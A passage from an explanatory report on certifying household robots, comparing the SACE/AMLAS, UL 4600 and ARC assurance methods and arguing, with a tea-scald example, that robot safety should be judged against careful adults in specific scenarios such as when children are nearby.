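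The upgrades in EmbodiedGovBench changed versions and permissions, but a real update may also change how firmly a robot grips a cup. The benchmark can't detect harmful changes like that, so a maker would still have to repeat its physical tests.

### What the methods require before wide release

The table compares the York methods and UL 4600 with ARC, the scheme described earlier that approves robots site by site.

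| | SACE and AMLAS | UL 4600 | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The maker defines and validates them | The safety case covers the stated conditions | Approval covers one class of task at one site |
| Numerical threshold | None; the maker brings its own | None | Suggested hours and intervention rates |
| Who checks | Reviewers, not necessarily from outside | The maker and an independent assessor, possibly an employee | An outside body, then the site operator |
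| After release | Outside SACE's scope | The safety case continues | Harm suspends or ends the approval |

All of these methods require a maker to state where and how the robot will work, and to produce evidence for that specific use. The York methods and UL 4600 also require an argument that connects test results to the hazards, not just a list of passed tests. All of the methods allow approval to be reconsidered if new information undermines it, though SACE leaves monitoring after release to others.

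The sources differ most on numerical thresholds and independent assessment. Only ARC suggests numerical thresholds. UL 4600 leaves the target open, which suits a standard for many kinds of machine but gives a regulator little to enforce. A regulator could combine these approaches by requiring a UL 4600-style safety case, setting the target itself, and requiring an outside assessor for robots used near children or patients.

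Even a well-organised safety case may not be convincing for a learned robot. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unsolved problem. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) describes gaps that engineers have to close before these systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones, and proposes extensions to the usual methods that might reduce those gaps.

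### How safe is safe enough, and compared with whom?

SACE's top claim is that a machine is "sufficiently safe", but the method assumes that phrase has already been defined. AMLAS suggests that makers base their criteria on an existing system, on standards or on the views of people who know the setting. For the tea robot, the existing system is a person handling the cup, and a standard on robot hazards won't specify how many scalds are acceptable.

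Hawkins and colleagues describe how hard it has been to decide how safe self-driving cars should be. The Law Commission in Britain asked the public whether such a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority.

The choice of comparison matters as much for a robot that serves tea. An owner whose hands shake may scald herself often, so a robot that is less safe than a careful adult could still make her safer. Her visiting grandchild gets none of that benefit and might face a new danger. The robot would pass a comparison with the owner but might fail one with a careful adult.

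An average injury rate can hide a higher risk in some situations. Suppose people carrying tea scald someone once per million deliveries when no child is nearby and 10 times per million when one is, while a robot's rates are 0.2 and 20. If children are nearby in 5% of deliveries, people cause 1.45 scalds per million overall and the robot causes 1.19. The robot causes 18% fewer scalds overall but twice as many when a child is nearby.

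Hawkins and colleagues mention that cars could instead be judged on their performance in specific scenarios, so that the risk falls more fairly. That seems the better approach for household robots. A regulator could require a robot to be at least as safe as a careful adult whenever a child is nearby, and accept a comparison with the owner when she is alone and has agreed to the risk. The regulator should publish these comparisons before makers run their tests, because a maker that has seen its results will prefer whichever comparison its robot passes.
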